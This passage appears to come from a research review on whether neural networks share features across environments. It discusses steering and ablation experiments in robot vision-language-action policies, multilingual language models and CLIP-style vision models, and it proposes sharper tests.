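π0.5 produces each plan by starting from random numbers and refining them over ten rounds. These starting numbers are one of the few things the injection doesn't change. In simulation, they differed between the recording and the injected run, which may be why the injected movements resembled task A's only loosely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 in one full-strength test. On the physical arm, Grant and colleagues reused the recording's starting numbers too, which brings the test even closer to a replay of the original commands.

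The displaced-object test does not distinguish between these explanations either. The recorded run had the object in its old position, so injecting activations from just before the output should send the arm there. The run without the injection is more informative about the policy. The arm went to the new position, so the policy must normally use the object's visible location, at least for shifts of this size.

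The arm could also return to the old position without any stored coordinates. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in the hand's position, not positions in the workspace, so if two episodes start with the arm in the same pose, repeating the same changes takes it to the same place. Grant and colleagues note a related ambiguity, that the coordinates could be relative to the scene instead of absolute. They say that moving the entire simulated world would distinguish the two, but they did not try this. Starting the arm in a different pose would also help, because repeating the same changes would then miss the old position by the size of the shift, while a program bound to workspace coordinates would still reach it.

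Another result suggests that the override rate is a coarse measure. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recording's time steps before injecting them, the rate fell only from 100 to 87 percent on nine pairs of tasks, and to between 70 and 72 percent on three other fine-tuned models. A shuffled recording cannot reproduce a grasp followed by a placement, so a high rate must partly reflect a general tendency to move in task A's direction. By a stricter measure, which compares the shape of the entire path, π0.5 stayed closer to task A in 90.7 percent of Goal episodes, 86.4 percent of Spatial episodes and 45.8 percent of long ones, although Grant and colleagues attribute the last figure to differences in length.

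Grant and colleagues think SmolVLA's rate is low because its layers for processing the scene alternate with layers for planning the movement, which makes the injection less effective. The rate may also be low for a technical reason. They replaced π0.5's full activations at a layer, but in SmolVLA they could replace only what one component of the layer added. The rest passed through unchanged, including some information about scene B. The difference between 52.1 and 99.6 percent therefore does not show that SmolVLA's features are less tied to their scenes.

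The policies' behaviour provides better evidence that they depend on position. In one LIBERO task, π0.5 failed in all 25 episodes from one range of starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 from the neighbouring ranges. Grant and colleagues also cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent, and work by Li, which found that an earlier model, π0, maps the names of objects to the places where they appeared in demonstrations. These failures show that the policy handles unfamiliar positions poorly, but not which features cause the problem.

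Another of their experiments, which changed the backbone instead of the action expert, provides evidence for something like a task concept. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, so π0.5's input no longer specified which of ten tasks to perform in the same scene. The policy completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a single direction to the activations at layer 2 of the backbone, calculated from the difference between the real instruction and the filler. Success rose to 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 for the real instruction, 6 for a random direction and 2 for the direction calculated for another task.

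This edit happens early enough for the rest of the network to combine the goal with what the robot sees. Similar edits, made separately at each instruction token instead of with one common direction, worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. However, Grant and colleagues calculated every edit from the scene in which they tested it, so their results show that a direction can select a goal, but not that it selects the same goal in another scene. Adding the direction for "put the bowl on the plate" in a different kitchen would test that. If the robot found the new bowl and plate, this would be much better evidence of a shared task feature than any injection into the last layers.

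### Features chosen by behavioural events

In both studies, it is difficult to decide which moments in different tasks count as the same situation. Swann and colleagues looked at the video frames on which a feature was active and judged what the frames had in common. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues instead found the events first, without looking at the features (*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026).

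The method approximates the path of the robot's hand by a series of straight lines and treats the points where the lines meet as key moments. It groups these moments by what the camera shows, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the task has progressed. An SAE feature scores high if its activity briefly spikes, or switches on or off, at one kind of moment, and scores low if it is active all the time.

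Jin and colleagues tested the highest-scoring features by scaling their activity up or down while the robot worked. In OpenVLA, changing single features lowered the success rate, and the effects were stronger than when features were chosen by average activity. In π0.5, changing single features barely affected the backbone, while changing features in the action expert caused failures under almost any score-based ranking.

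Shared features are hard to find in the action expert because so many different edits make it fail. Grant and colleagues report a similar result for π0.5's expert, where in most layers at least 40 percent of their ablations reduced success in a task by 50 percentage points or more. If removing a feature stops the robot in every task, the feature could have a common function, or the expert could be so sensitive that any disturbance stops the robot. As with the transistors that stopped all three games on the Atari chip, a researcher would have to check which step of the task fails to tell these explanations apart.

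Across the five VLAs that Grant and colleagues studied, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. In one set of LIBERO tasks, removing features chosen for their association with a concept left π0.5's success rate at 93 percent, while removing features chosen for their correlation with movement lowered it by 14 percentage points. The concept features may have backups elsewhere in the model, or they may be only superficially shared.

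Jin and colleagues' method is a useful starting point for comparing environments, but it groups events separately within each task, so a grasp in the soup task and a grasp in the drawer task belong to different groups. To find shared features, a researcher would need to match the groups across tasks, choose features in one task and change them in another. A game agent has no robot hand, so the key moments would have to come from something else, such as sudden changes in the movement of the car or the maze figure. The method would also miss events that don't change the path, as Jin and colleagues note for a robot whose grip slips.

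Another approach is to train a linear probe to read a known property. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues study whether features relevant to movement can be separated linearly in VLAs. Grant and colleagues report that the smallest linear change needed to reach a chosen probe reading altered π0.5's grasp and choice of object on a physical robot. Fitting such a probe in one scene and using it to control the robot in another would combine the transfer and steering tests.

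Probes can also track properties that take more than one number to describe, which single SAE features may miss. A position in the workspace has three coordinates, so the network may represent it with three directions. An SAE may split that space into many features, each active in one area. These features could look memorised even if the policy uses the same three directions in every scene. To check for this, a researcher could fit a probe for the target's position on half the scenes, test it on the other half, and see whether the features classified as memorised combine to form the same position code.

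### Where the two main studies agree and conflict

Swann et al. and Grant et al. both find that fine-tuned VLAs depend heavily on the scenes and movements in their training data. The two groups seem to disagree about what transfers. Swann et al. report individual features that work across tasks and scenes, while Grant et al. describe movements tied to the positions where they were learned.

The two findings are compatible if the policy uses common features for the stage of a task but gets the object's location from other information. Adding F128 leaves most activations unchanged, so the policy can still locate the object from the current image while the feature keeps the arm in the stage before a grasp. Replacing the activations in the last layers of the action expert removes all the information in them, including information about the current scene. The experiments also change different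 parts of the network, since F128 is in an early-middle layer of the backbone.

Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature cannot distinguish an object from its usual position, because the two go together in training. F1902, for example, might send the arm to the basket or to the place where the basket normally stands. Steering F128 and F1902 after moving the object and the basket would show which explanation is right. If the arm hovered above the object in its new place, F128 would be a shared feature that uses the visible scene. If it hovered above the old place, F128 would still be shared across several tasks but would depend on a location learned for each one.

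The studies conflict more directly over how to train the SAEs. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's backbone activations with the output of SAEs trained on such averages, the robot failed every episode at each of the first 13 layers, including the one that contains F128. The action expert kept most of its performance with SAEs that processed each token separately, but averaging reduced its success on four sets of tasks from 89.9 to 3.3 percent.

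This does not invalidate F128, whose effect on the robot does not depend on how well the SAE reproduces everything else. But it means the averaged activations leave out information the policy needs, so the memorised share describes only part of the network. Jin and colleagues' SAEs for OpenVLA explained at least 91 percent of the variation in its activations at four layers, but substituting the SAE's output for the activations reduced success from 68 percent to almost zero at three of them. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well by the usual measure and still miss what matters for behaviour.

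Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO and applied them to its activations in a simulation of another robot arm, the WidowX. At the first layer, the SAE explained 99 percent of the variation in the LIBERO activations but only 34 percent in the WidowX activations. By the middle of the network, it explained none of the variation in the WidowX activations. They describe the SAEs' dictionaries as environment-specific.

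The features may be less specific than this suggests. If X-VLA's activations have a different average in each environment, that constant shift alone could ruin the reconstruction, even if the directions for grasping and carrying were identical. The comparison is also weak evidence about sharing within one agent if the two sets of activations came from separately fine-tuned copies. A better test would use one set of weights for both arms, subtract each environment's average, and train a single SAE on the combined data. The researcher could then steer and remove each grasp feature with both arms. This would also address one of the main weaknesses of the analogy, which is that the policy has only ever controlled one body.

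## Evidence from language models

Among models whose individual features researchers have traced, the closest counterpart to different environments is different human languages. A multilingual language model uses one set of weights for English, French and Chinese, and usually has to infer the language from the text. The words differ between languages, but much of the meaning is the same, so the model could learn the concept "small" once for all languages or separately for each. Translations also give researchers inputs with the same meaning in different languages, while a paddle game and a maze have no such matched inputs.

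### One question in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it imitates the computation that the model's neurons perform on a layer's activations instead of reconstructing the activations themselves. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the next word.

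The three graphs have the same outline:

1. Early features register the language, for instance from the opening quotation mark, while others respond to the particular words.
2. In the middle layers, features that are active in many languages represent the operation (finding an opposite) and its operand (smallness). Together they activate features for "large".
3. Near the output, the "large" features combine with the language features, and the model produces the word in the right language.

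Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to stay in all three graphs after pruning. Most of the candidate features were therefore inactive or unimportant in at least one language, even though the prompts were the same short sentence in each language.

Lindsey and colleagues then swapped each part separately. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and activated "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

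These swaps are the kind of test proposed earlier for the contact direction. They are good evidence of shared functional features, but they have limits. The synonym features were made six times as active as on their original prompt, although the answer changed at about four times in every language. The prompts are also a favourable selection, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Part of the path from "opposite" to "large" runs through attention, which the graphs do not trace.

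"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measures how much features are shared across languages, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each layer, it divides the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one, and compares the result with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features overlap most in the middle layers and are highly language-specific in the first and last layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Translations share names and numbers as well as meaning, which could inflate the overlap. However, identical numbers should also raise it in the first layers, where it is low.

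### The same sum in unrelated texts

Another example from Lindsey and colleagues may be closer to separate games, because its texts share almost nothing except a calculation. On the prompt "36+59", they found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to work out the volume's year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

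When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature to predict the year in the citation. For the astronomical table, the researchers report only that the feature is active.

A shared calculation can also lead to different outputs. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate step. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier for games, where one detector registers contact and a separate signal determines the response.

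### Grammar and translation

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features shared across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each language and grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, on activations from a middle layer, then found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe.

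The sets for different languages overlapped by up to 50 percent, or about 21 shared features for two sets of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The sets for different concepts overlapped by only 13.9 percent on average, so a few features that influence every probe do not fully explain the overlap between languages.

Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61 percent, and removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64 percent. These results show which features the probes depend on, but not which ones the model uses to generate text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the generated text.

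Their translation experiment is a better test of behaviour. Changing one feature while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without affecting other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. They also had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense, so the effects were similar across languages but not identical.

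The SAEs may make sharing look more common than it is, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that English-only SAEs represent rarer language-specific features weakly or not at all. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their SAEs could reconstruct activations from other languages, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still lack a rare feature.

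The best causal evidence for a single feature comes from the only recurring translation feature in Gemma 2 that behaved as expected. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* found this feature using English, Chinese and Japanese, and tested it on 23 language combinations that also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling the feature's activity improved translation in all 23, by 1.00 to 7.46 points on COMET, an automatic quality score, and removing it made translation worse in all 23. The feature passes both the steering and ablation tests in far more settings than any game or robot feature discussed so far.

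The 21 recurring features that failed in each model may still be important. In Gemma 3, removing one of the rejected features lowered the COMET score by 10.49 to 19.72 points in the four settings used for the search, compared with 3.29 to 4.15 for the feature the study accepted. The study rejected the feature with the larger effect because doubling its activity also made translation worse, but a feature that the model needs at about its normal strength would behave the same way. The rejected feature could have a common function in translation, or it could be so basic that removing it damages any text. Removing it during other tasks and examining the errors would help distinguish these cases.

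### Language, arithmetic and code

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models place inputs with similar meanings near one another even when their forms differ. They compared activations for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The same was true of arithmetic written in digits and in words, and they report related results for images and audio.

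Such comparisons need careful baselines because a model's activations may all point in roughly the same direction, which makes any two inputs look similar. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the similarity of unrelated pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) controls for both this effect and code length when comparing programming languages. Even with good controls, similarity between whole activations does not identify the features responsible, so the causal tests matter more.

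Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama-3's activations for "Bad" from those for "Good" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This English direction changed the text's sentiment about as well as one computed from Spanish or Chinese words. If the model had a separate sentiment feature for each language, the English direction should have worked less well.

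Adding a direction from the English word "end" to "start" in Llama-2 also changed the code it wrote. The model gave Python's `range` function two arguments instead of one in up to 67 percent of 159 cases. In arithmetic, a direction computed from number words made models write a number one lower than the correct one. For example, they completed "4=1+" with "2+1" instead of "3". At the highest rate, more than 90 percent of 846 expressions changed in this way.

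Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the edit affected the model's reasoning, but any model that can add would probably continue with "+1" after writing "4=1+2". Wu and colleagues also made this edit in a late layer, so it may have changed the number the model was about to write and not an earlier representation of quantity.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether features are interchangeable. While a model worked on a mathematics problem in one language, they replaced the values of shared features with those from another language and measured how much the output changed. The swap should change little if the features do the same job in both languages. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to favour features common to several languages. This training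 helped progressively in Qwen, had no functional benefit in Gemma and gave mixed results in Llama and Phi. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that the training mainly amplifies common structure that a model already has, so the degree of sharing probably differs between models.

### Neurons that serve one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for the opposite of a shared feature. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each of seven languages, scaled those frequencies to sum to one, and calculated their entropy:

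H = −∑ₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the scaled frequency for language *k*. The entropy is 0 for a neuron active in only one language and ln 7, or about 1.95, for one equally active in all seven. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that were rarely active in every language. They chose the 1 percent cutoff themselves, so it does not show how much of the model is language-specific.

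Switching off one language's neurons greatly increased the model's prediction error in that language and had little effect on its error in most other languages. The effects were less selective when the largest Llama-2 model answered open questions. The table shows some of the scores GPT-4 gave these answers, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
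|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons reduced performance by 1.62 points in French and 1.50 in Spanish. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons also hurt Spanish slightly more (1.02 points) than Vietnamese (0.96). Many of these neurons are therefore not strictly private to one language, although the model clearly has parts that matter much more for some languages than for others.

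Language-specific neurons seem to handle the form of a language more than its content. Llama-2 has thousands of them in its second layer and over a thousand in each of the last four, but only about 100 per layer through most of the middle. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for simplified Chinese, the model still described standing on top of Mount Everest, but in traditional characters mixed with English. Activating the Indonesian neurons raised the share of answers in Indonesian from 40 to 99 percent, while the quality of the answers hardly changed. The existence of language-specific neurons is therefore compatible with the middle layers having features shared across languages.

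Some neurons that seem specific to a language may instead respond to its script. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons they identified for Chinese and Japanese were the same, which they attribute to the characters the two languages share. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that features associated with a language may track its writing system, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title. In a game agent, a feature that seems specific to the maze might likewise respond only to the colour of its walls. Serbian would be a good test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, like one game with two sets of graphics.

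### Whether an English-centred space is shared

Several studies suggest that the shared features are biased towards English. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict from them. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used it on Llama-2 with prompts in other languages and often found English words in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues found that, from layer 17 until almost the last layer of Llama-3, the activations for Chinese text were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself.

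This could mean that the model translates everything into English and then uses English features. By the definitions used here, such features would still be shared if Chinese text activates them and the model needs them to continue that text, regardless of which language they came from. For the same reason, a maze detector that developed from a driving detector would count as shared.

The difference still matters, because a model that converted everything into English words would lose distinctions that English does not make. For example, French and German have separate verbs for knowing a fact and knowing a person (*savoir* and *connaître*, *wissen* and *kennen*), while English has one. A researcher could check whether features in the middle layers distinguish the two meanings when the model translates from German to French. *Do Llamas Work in English?* favours the view that the model works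 with concepts biased towards English rather than first translating into English.

The bias seems to follow the training data. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, favours Chinese words in its middle layers even when it reads English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, does not clearly favour any language, but translations still produce similar activations in it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) varied the data directly. They trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored features with the same kind of entropy measure that Tang and colleagues used. In all these models, including the one without English, the features were most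 multilingual in the middle layers.

Common features can form without a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues also call the pattern a property of the architecture, which is harder to establish from models of one type. Their four-layer models did not show it, perhaps because they were too shallow, but these models were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, which could explain the difference. The entropy measures only where a feature is active, not what effect it has. Harrasse and colleagues did change the output language by intervening on features in the final layers, but that tests the language-specific part of the model, not the common part.

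English can still have a special role. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual "large" features have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese counterparts, which depend more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that directions computed from English steer output in other languages better than directions computed from those languages. This partly conflicts with Wu and colleagues, who found the two kinds of direction about equally effective. Neither result suggests separate copies for each language.

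In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) question how much the logit lens can show. They compared it with a method that groups activations into one cluster per language and matches each new activation to the cluster it resembles. On the same activations, the logit lens gave English considerably more weight, while the clustering method favoured the language of the task. In models that the researchers followed during training, the two methods rarely agreed on the dominant language.

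Neither method measures sharing directly. The logit lens shows which words the output layer can extract, and that layer may itself favour English. The clusters show which language the model is processing, but separate clusters do not rule out shared features, as with the map of the ten-game Atari network. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites activation-patching experiments that avoid this problem by changing the language and the concept independently.

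Shared features may also change as a model learns more languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English and a second language with models trained on English alone. In 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed the relationships between English concepts more than those relationships varied among the English-only models. For example, "wedding dress" might move along some scale of meaning in a direction that depends on the second language. Similarly, an agent might learn a slightly different contact feature for driving because it also plays the maze.

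### Agents that use tools or play text games

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied tool-using agents that explicitly translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. With run length controlled, removing the translation tool made the agents' actions less consistent across languages in the three models that relied heavily on English, but not in the fourth, which relied on it least. Models told to reason in the task's own language complied less than 1 percent of the time.

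This evidence is about behaviour, but it also shows a fairly trivial way shared features could arise. Once an agent has translated a Chinese task, the rest of its input is in English, so it uses the same features as in an English task. A language-model agent that describes each game in words before choosing a move could do something similar. Researchers should therefore look for shared features both while the agent is reading the screen and after it has written the description.

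*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) studies a setting closer to games. It probes Llama-2-7B agents in two text environments, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, and steers them along the difference between their activations in successful and failed attempts. The study seems to train a separate agent and separate probes for each environment, so its results do not show whether one agent would use the same "going well" direction in both. The rewards also differ, since ScienceWorld gives points for intermediate goals and ALFWorld gives them only at the end. A direction that tracks recent rewards in ScienceWorld might therefore have no rewards to track during an ALFWorld attempt.

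### How far languages resemble games

In language models, the features closest to the input and output tend to be specific to one language, while those in the middle are more often shared across languages. Theory predicts the same pattern for an agent trained on games with different screens and controls. But games may lack several of the things that help languages share features.

Different languages describe the same world. French and Chinese speakers both need words for size, heat and opposites, and the facts about these things do not change with the language. A language model's task, predicting the next token, is also the same in every language. The maze and the driving game may differ in their physics, goals and controls, so their features may have less in common.

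Web pages also link languages through translations, foreign words, names and numerals, and some contain questions that call for an answer in another language. No frame shows the paddle game and the maze together. The mOthello result suggests that such links matter. Translation also exposes a model to many combinations of input and output language, which should favour shared routes according to the theory of Saxe and colleagues. An agent with separate controls for each game does not get this variety.

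Model size may also affect how many features are shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the four-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues lacked the usual pattern. Many game agents have only a few layers, so they may share less than a large language model would on the same games. They may instead share more, because games with the same arrow keys and simple graphics could have more in common on the surface than English and Chinese do.

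A closer test would be to train one language model on both ScienceWorld and ALFWorld and look for a feature that activates when an object the agent needs is inside a closed container. Removing the feature should make the agent fail to open containers in both worlds. Because both worlds use English, the researcher would then replace the object and command names in one of them with invented words and train a second model. If that model also had one such feature for both worlds, the sharing could not depend on the words they have in common. If it had a separate feature for each world, the shared feature in the first model probably came from the language rather than the structure of the tasks.

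## Evidence from vision and multimodal models

Vision networks start from pixels, as game agents do, so they are in some ways a closer comparison than language models. A single network may have to perform different tasks on pictures, or recognise the same things in photographs and drawings. A multimodal network may have to represent the same thing in both images and text, which look nothing alike.

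### Faces and objects in one network

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in their design required it. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages used general visual processing, and only the final stages had components dedicated to faces.

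A later study, *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, describes the design in detail. The network learned 1,714 face identities and 423 kinds of object. It had one output layer for all 2,137 categories, so it had to distinguish faces from objects as well as one face from another. None of the object categories was "face", but many of the object photographs contained faces.

The separate systems do not seem to duplicate each other. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly on objects, so the two tasks apparently need different features. In this report's terms, the late features are private because they do different jobs. This result is compatible with the addition experiment of Csordás and colleagues but does not replicate it, because the two jobs in that experiment were identical.

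As a control, Dobs and colleagues looked at other visual categories and found that these also separated, to varying degrees. Separation is therefore not unique to faces, and its extent depends on the tasks.

Finding units that respond mainly to faces is not enough to show that a network has learned a separate system for them. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of the image network AlexNet and compared its responses to faces and to 15 other classes. They still found face-selective units in the last convolutional layer. A researcher who counts the units that respond mainly to one game should therefore make the same count in an untrained copy of the agent.

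Silencing the units is a better test. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports that silencing face-selective units impaired recognition most where those units had been most active, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was −0.54 when the researchers silenced only the most selective 1 percent of units in each layer. This pattern suggests that "face-selective" units also contribute to recognising other things. The units in different layers still seem to form one pathway, because silencing those in the first five layers strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to its response to other categories.

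In a double dissociation, silencing one part harms only the first task and silencing another harms only the second. Most researchers would accept this pattern as proof of two systems, but *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that it can mislead when researchers damage only one part at a time.

### The same object in different styles

Recognising a dog in both a photograph and a sketch resembles playing one game with two sets of graphics. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) studied this in CLIP, a type of model with one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes the two encoders produce similar embeddings (lists of numbers) for an image and its caption. The model can then classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a sketch of a dog".

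Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models mostly on photographs and varied which other styles the training data included. They tested the models on sketches of a fixed set of classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the test's list of labels | 28.1% |
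| The same, plus sketches only of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety helped even when it included no sketches. Adding sketches of some classes on the list made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspect the model learns that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches, which is false for the classes being tested. A game agent could learn a similar shortcut. If trucks appear only in the driving game, the agent may treat maze graphics as evidence that no truck is present, and fail to avoid a truck in the maze even though its truck detector works there.

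To see whether better generalisation came with more shared features, Kempf and colleagues trained SAEs on the image embeddings and compared the most important features for each class across styles. The overlap was higher in models trained on photographs and several other styles than in models trained almost only on photographs, by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 points for sketches. These modest differences, from a few models, are consistent with the idea that generalisation depends on shared features, but the comparison does not test that idea.

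The models failed on one style, Quickdraw, which consists of very simple drawings. One model classified 50.7 percent of these drawings correctly when it had seen the class in that style during training, but just 1.7 percent when it had seen the class only in other styles. If the model used the same features to recognise dogs in drawings and photographs, it should have done much better on classes it had seen only in other styles.

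Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. When they removed the style from every caption, the embeddings of the Quickdraw images moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7 percent. They then looked at earlier layers. For each class in each style, they built a small circuit from the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and the neurons that most influenced those. The Quickdraw circuits shared fewer neurons with the circuits for other styles. Their wiring was also less similar, with an average similarity score of 0.218, compared with 0.268 for the other styles.

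The network seems to use partly separate, parallel circuits to produce the same embedding for "dog", so a researcher who compared only the final embeddings could have concluded that the features were shared. The difference in circuit similarity is small, though, and circuits traced on misclassified pictures may differ only because the model misclassified them. A direct test would be to silence the neurons that matter most for dogs in photographs and check whether the model still recognises the drawings of dogs it recognised before.

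Kempf and colleagues' test on unseen combinations would suit game agents well because it doesn't require searching for features. A researcher could train an agent on one game in two graphic styles, show one type of enemy in only the first style, and then introduce it in the second. If the agent avoids the enemy at once, it probably uses some of the same features for both styles.

Probe transfer is another measure of sharing across styles. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of several image networks for photographs, then tested the classifiers on images in other styles. The SAE column gives the accuracy when the classifier used SAE features instead of the network's own activations.

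| Network and test images | Own activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, photographs | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2, sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| DINOv2, paintings, cartoons and other artworks | 75.2% | 66.3% |
| ResNet, photographs | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, sketches | 28.8% | 25.4% |

The two networks do almost equally well on photographs, but DINOv2's features transfer to sketches far better than the ResNet's, which were learned only from the ImageNet photographs. A good score on the trained style is therefore weak evidence of shared features, as with the CoinRun agents, which all did well on their training levels.

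The drop of almost nine points on artworks may reflect a limitation of the SAEs. Olson and colleagues trained them on photographs, so the SAEs may lack features that matter more in paintings and cartoons.

### Features for images and for text

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known claim that one unit can respond to a thing in any form. It reports neurons in CLIP that responded to photographs of something, drawings of it and its written name. One responded to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These neurons are in the image encoder, so the word reached them as a picture of letters. They are evidence of features shared across several kinds of image, but they do not show that the image and text encoders share features.

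Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared real text with images. They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from CLIP and three similar models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature *i*, they calculated a modality score:

*M*ᵢ = E_image[*z*ᵢ] / (E_image[*z*ᵢ] + E_text[*z*ᵢ])

Here E_image[*z*ᵢ] is the feature's average strength on images and E_text[*z*ᵢ] is its average strength on text. The score is 1 for a feature active only on images, 0 for one active only on text, and 0.5 for one equally strong on both.

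In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. The split was sharper when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted the features by their average strength, which means almost all the activity came from features that responded to one modality. This result does not seem to depend on the particular SAE. In SigLIP2, 512 of 4,096 features accounted for about 99 percent of total activation, and SAEs trained with different random seeds found nearly the same directions for those 512. The strongest features also stayed much the same when the training mix ranged from five images per text to five texts per image.

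Judged only by when they activate, most of these features are specific to one modality. But Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the SAE itself can create this pattern, because it keeps only the highest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a "surfboard" direction has a value of 0.4 for both pictures of surfboards and captions that mention them, but a constant difference between the modalities adds 0.1 to every image and subtracts 0.1 from every text. If the cutoff is 0.45, the feature is active on the pictures (0.5) and inactive on the captions (0.3). The feature then appears to be specific to images, although the direction responds to surfboards equally in both modalities.

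To find out how often this might happen, they used each feature's direction to classify embeddings as image or text. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so those directions carry almost no information about modality, even though their features fire only for images or only for text. But most of the strongest features separated images from text very well. The cutoff may explain many of the single-modality features, but probably not the ones that dominate the embeddings.

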